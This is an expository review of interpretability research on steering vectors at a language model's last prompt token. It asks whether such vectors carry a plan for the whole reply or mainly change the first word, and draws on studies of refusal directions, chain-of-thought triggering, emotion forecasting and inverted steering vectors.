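Suppose a researcher averages the last-token states of a hundred harmful requests, which a chat model refuses, and of a hundred harmless ones, which it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a steering vector, and adding it while the model reads a harmless request makes the model refuse. At least three explanations fit this result, and only the third involves a plan for the reply. The vector may carry a judgement that the request is harmful, which leads the model to refuse. It may make "Sorry" more likely as the first word, after which the model writes whatever usually follows. Or it may carry an intended course for the whole reply, such as declining, giving a reason and offering an alternative.

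Even adding the vector only at the last prompt token cannot separate these explanations, because a changed first word could still produce all the later changes. A researcher can test this by starting the reply with the word the vector favours, without adding the vector, and measuring how much of the vector's effect this reproduces. The reverse test adds the vector but forces the model to start with its ordinary first word. If the effect disappears, it depended on the opening. A researcher can also measure something late in the reply that the opening does not reveal, such as the format of a final answer. To test whether the vector carries a judgement about the prompt, a researcher can ask the model about the prompt itself.

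### Judging a request and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the researchers looked at harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room because the wording sounds violent.

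At each layer, they averaged the states of the refused harmful requests and those of the answered harmless ones. They then scored each exception by which average its state $h$ was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

At the last token of the instruction, the states for harmful requests that the model had answered were closer on average to the harmful group, and the states for harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last template token, the states grouped instead by whether the model would refuse. This happened in all three models, although in Llama 2 the refusal grouping appeared only in the later layers.

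The researchers also computed a difference in means at each position. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the template had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the states of refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. The harmfulness directions varied with the type of risk, while the refusal directions were very similar across types.

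A vector from the last template token therefore seems to carry little of the judgement that the request is harmful. The results do not show whether it influences the first word or encodes a plan for the reply. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, and the researchers counted any reply containing one of these phrases as a refusal. Hidden states that encoded only the word "Sorry" would group in the same way.

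They tested the judgement directly by asking after each request whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request. Steering towards harmfulness changed many of these answers to "Certainly", so the harmfulness direction altered how the model assessed the request. Steering towards refusal mostly left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions differ. But the model answered in one word, and they steered every token of the instruction, so the test cannot show whether the refusal direction carries a plan to refuse or just pushes the model towards words like "No".

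### How one word can redirect a reply

Once a model has written a word, every later position can attend to it, and the model has learned from its training text to continue consistently with it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* gives the example of a model asked for the current British head of state. The answer should be a queen if the model's reasoning gives the year as 2021 and a king if it gives 2024. The paper suggests that unexpected forks of this kind would indicate that the outcome is determined as each token is sampled.

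An ordinary word can be the point where two continuations diverge. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) weakens a direction in Llama 3.2 3B that favours common words. In one maths problem, the unaltered model started its solution with "The" and left out the 24 weeks mentioned in the problem. After the change, it started with "Each", included the 24 weeks and got the right answer. The unaltered model had already ranked "Each" second or third, so the intervention only had to change the order. The paper presents this as an illustration, since it did not test the change of word separately from the change to the hidden states.

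He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, steered models only at the first generation step, when the last prompt token's state produces the first word. The prompts were school maths problems from GSM8K with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation. One steering method added the difference between the mean last-prompt-token states for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked for a direct answer. The other boosted between one and ten sparse autoencoder units that responded differently to the two kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

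| Model | Direct answer, no steering | Vector from last prompt token | Selected units | Prompt asking for steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

Steering at a single token made a model that had been guessing work through the problem instead. In an example from Llama, the most likely first tokens without steering were a dollar sign and numbers such as "16". With steering, the most likely was "Let", which often begins a worked solution. The ordinary vector did much worse than the selected units in Qwen and Gemma. On logic puzzles, the ordinary vector raised Llama's score from 50.8% to 56.0%, but the answers stayed about three tokens long, so the model was not writing out its reasoning. He and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly captured differences specific to the maths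 prompts.

Boosting the single best unit in Llama worked at the first step, but the effect dropped sharply at later steps, and the score soon approached that of the unsteered model. He et al. take this to mean that the unit switches the model into a reasoning mode. The same pattern would appear if boosting the unit only influenced the choice of first word, since a model that has already written "16" has given its answer.

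Two of their controls suggest that the units represent more than a style of opening. The unit in Llama was less active when a prompt asked for words like "First" and "Therefore" without any calculation than when a prompt asked for a direct answer. When they suppressed 25 of these units in Qwen3 4B under the step-by-step prompt, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies stayed about as long. However, they suppressed the units at every token of the prompt and the reply, so this control shows that the model uses them while it reasons, but doesn't show that the last prompt token stores a course of reasoning.

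### Supplying the opening word by hand

The missing comparison for "Let" is an unsteered reply that starts with that word. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, using vectors trained by reinforcement learning instead of vectors made by subtracting average states. They added a vector, initially all zeros, at every token at one layer and trained only that vector, with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six maths benchmarks, with each token sampled according to its probability. Layer 27 is the last layer.

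| What the researchers changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 27 | 29.4% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% |
| Vector at layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| Training the whole model | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector closed just over half of the gap between the original model and full training. Like any change to the top-layer state, it can only affect the scores of the next token. It pointed most strongly towards "To", and the largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first word of the reply. A solution that begins with "To" probably goes on to state what must be found and how to find it.

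Sinii and colleagues then appended "To" to each prompt and ran the original model without any vector. The score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. This is the clearest demonstration that a steering vector can greatly improve long answers mostly by changing one word. Anyone who saw only the improved solutions might have concluded that the vector carried a problem-solving method.

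In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the reply, but it closed only a modest part of the gap. Appending "Step" also improved the original model. When the model always took the most probable token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later words.

Vectors at earlier layers had further effects. As well as promoting "To", the vector at layer 26 of Qwen favoured words for the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and tokens that start a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that these words may stop the model from finishing too early. Most of the vector's effect passed through the feed-forward part of the final layer, with little change in which tokens the model attended to.

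To compare layers, the researchers measured the average change that each vector caused in the top-layer states. The changes from layers 0 to 26 had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the change from the last layer. The change an early vector caused soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers, so early vectors did not simply turn into later ones as they passed through the layers. The researchers leave open how the middle-layer vectors work.

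An opening word cannot explain all of the gain from the middle layers. Appending "To" raises the score to about 25%, while the vector at layer 14 raises it to 40%. But these vectors act on every token of the reply, so the remaining 15 points could come from many small effects during generation rather than from anything stored at the end of the prompt.

### Steering one token and checking the end of the reply

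Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, added difference-in-means vectors at only the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four, and left the rest of the reply unsteered. They tested four open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two formatting tasks. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply, and lowered the models' scores on other questions less. On one harmful request, steering the last prompt token alone made the model start with "Sorry" and complete a refusal.

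That example could be explained by steering that changes only the first word, but the formatting tasks are harder to explain this way. The model had to solve a maths problem and give its answer either in a box or in plain text. It is hard to tell from the opening of a solution whether the answer will be boxed, yet brief steering at the start still influenced the format. Plain text is the harder case, because Zhu and Zhu suspect that the models prefer to box their answers, and a written instruction worked less well than steering for that format.

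They name two ways the effect could last. Steering may change an internal state that continues to govern the reply, or it may change the early words, which then influence the later ones. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two, but rerunning the model on the steered text without the vector would help. If the model still gave its answer in plain text, the words written so far would be enough to explain the format. If it went back to boxing the answer, the later positions must have depended on the altered states.

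Even the second outcome would not show that the model normally stores a plan at that token. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head with all other states held fixed, changing the state of an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. The proof requires certain conditions on the head's weights and does not extend to a whole model. Still, it suggests that a steering vector at the last prompt token may simply act like an extra instruction that later positions can attend to.

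They also work out how strong a vector at one token must be to replace a weaker one at several. If a head gives token $i$ the attention weight $a_i$, then steering a set of tokens $S$ with strength $\lambda$ is roughly the same as steering only token $j$ with strength

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to three steered tokens. Steering only the first would take twice the strength for the same effect, because its weight is half the total. In practice the difference can be much larger. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used strengths of up to 3 when steering every token, but up to 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama when steering only the last prompt token. Using the same strength for both would make steering the single token look useless. But a vector that strong may push the hidden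 state outside its normal range, so successful steering is weak evidence of what the model usually stores there.

Some properties respond poorly to steering at the prompt. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) tried to change verbs' tense and aspect, for instance from present to future. Steering during generation was consistently more effective than steering the prompt, and it worked best just before the verb. Steering the prompt succeeded only when the model's task was to repeat a sentence, and only if the vector was applied to all the verb tokens. This suggests the model determines a verb's tense when it reaches the verb.

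*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the hidden states of the first few generated tokens to predict whether steering will succeed, based on 1.4 million steered replies covering 150 concepts. This early prediction is consistent with both routes that Zhu and Zhu describe, since those states reflect both the vector and the words the model has just written.

### Forecasting the tone of a reply

A researcher can also use a steering vector for measurement, without adding it to anything. The projection of a state $h$ onto a vector $v$ is

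$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is larger the further the state lies in the direction of the vector. Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors in this way, projecting the last prompt token's state to forecast a trait before the model had written anything. Because these vectors come from the tokens of replies, a high projection means that the state at the end of the prompt already resembles the states of a model that is expressing the trait. This is more informative than a vector taken from the last prompt token, which might separate the two sets of prompts by something that never appears in a reply.

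The prompt may still explain the forecast. *Neural Transparency* (2025) generated system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level, and found that persona vector scores rose steadily with the level. But it compared those scores with the level in the system prompt, not with the trait in the reply. A state that encoded only the instruction to be flattering would give the same result. A harder test is to hold the instruction fixed and forecast which replies will show more of the trait.

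Emotion separates the prompt from the reply better, because a good assistant does not always share the user's mood. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, averaged the hidden states over each story from the 50th token on, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which states varied most in neutral text. Their prompts ended with "Assistant:", so the colon was the last prompt token.

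The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should differ from the tone of a suitable reply. In one, the user had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The emotion scores at the end of the user's message and at the colon had a correlation of only 0.11, so the scores at the colon did not just repeat the user's mood. The researchers then averaged the emotion scores over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores at the colon and 0.59 with the scores at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores at the colon account for about 76% of the variation in the reply's scores, and those at the end of the user's message for about 35%.

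Other tests changed one detail of a prompt. In one pair, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses. In the later layers, the "terrified" score at the colon was clearly higher for the larger dose. In another pair, a couple's marriage had been going either well or badly before a party, which both versions described in the same words. The "happy" score at the colon was much higher when the marriage was going well. Simple word matching cannot explain these results, because the last part of the prompt is the same within each pair.

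Despite the correlation of 0.87, the forecast covers only eight prompts and about one sentence of each reply. The reply to the cryptocurrency message begins "I'm concerned about this decision", so its tone is clear from the second word. The researchers also measured the reply's tone with the same vectors, and a human reader's ratings would have been more independent. The "loving" score rose at the colon for all eight prompts, so if the correlation pools all the emotions, part of it may reflect a warm tone that Claude uses in most replies.

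Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent the emotion relevant to the current or coming phrase. They looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's mood and found no convincing evidence of one. On their account, the model can recover the mood when it needs to by attending to earlier tokens. At the colon, the model would then prepare the tone of the next few words, and later it would work out the tone again from the text so far.

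*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may track the situation that goes with an emotion rather than the emotion itself. A high "terrified" score might then mean only that the model has recognised a dangerous dose. The forecast would work equally well in that case, but the state at the colon would encode a judgement about the prompt that leads to a concerned reply. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story method with 12 emotions, using fixed word vectors that ignore context. Averages of these vectors assigned new stories to the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing, even though the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. Much of what the story method picks up may therefore be vocabulary, although vocabulary alone would not explain the effect of the dose.

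### Directions that detect a property but do not control it

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that forecast a property well but produce less of it when added. They studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and tested five properties, including truthfulness, refusal and an inclination to seek wealth. For each head, they computed the difference between its mean output on texts that showed the property and its mean output on texts that did not.

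One vector in Qwen separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97. Adding it made the model choose wealth-seeking answers less often, subtracting it made the model choose them more often, and the score changed steadily with steering strength. Torop and colleagues call such directions inverted steering vectors. For each of 15 combinations of model and property, they steered every head that detected the property well and kept the three vectors with the strongest reversed effects, 45 in all. This shows that inverted steering vectors exist in all 15 combinations, but not that they are common.

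They also found a way to identify inverted vectors before the model writes anything. They steered one head and measured how the outputs of later heads changed at the last token of a question. An ordinary vector made the later heads respond as if the property were present, and an inverted one made them respond as if it were absent. This measure distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.91. They treat it as a diagnostic and do not claim that it explains the reversal.

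A common method steers whichever heads detect a property best. When Torop and colleagues used this method but reversed the sign of each vector that the measure identified as inverted, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Steering is known to be unreliable, and part of the reason may be that some vectors are added with the wrong sign.

More often, the direction that best detects a property controls it poorly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared the best direction for detecting a behaviour with the best one for causing it, in four models of one to nine billion parameters. The two directions were about 80 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.12 to 0.20), and the angle was practically the same before and after instruction tuning. Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the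 controlling one made Gemma 2 2B refuse 73% and 60% of the time in two test categories, with 1.8% false positives. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle does not predict how easy a behaviour is to steer.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) finds a similar result with conflicting instructions, such as one asking for a bulleted list and another for a numbered list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector based on average states separated the cases best, but an equal-weight average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, steered the model better.

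Probes can pick up information that the model never uses, so *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted them to directions where a change strongly affects later layers. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by a median of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama.

Researchers who extract vectors from the last prompt token often choose the layer that best separates their two sets of prompts. These results suggest choosing the layer by the vector's effect on the replies instead. The same caution applies to a vector that forecasts a reply's tone or trait, because the forecast doesn't show whether adding the vector will strengthen that property, weaken it or leave it unchanged.
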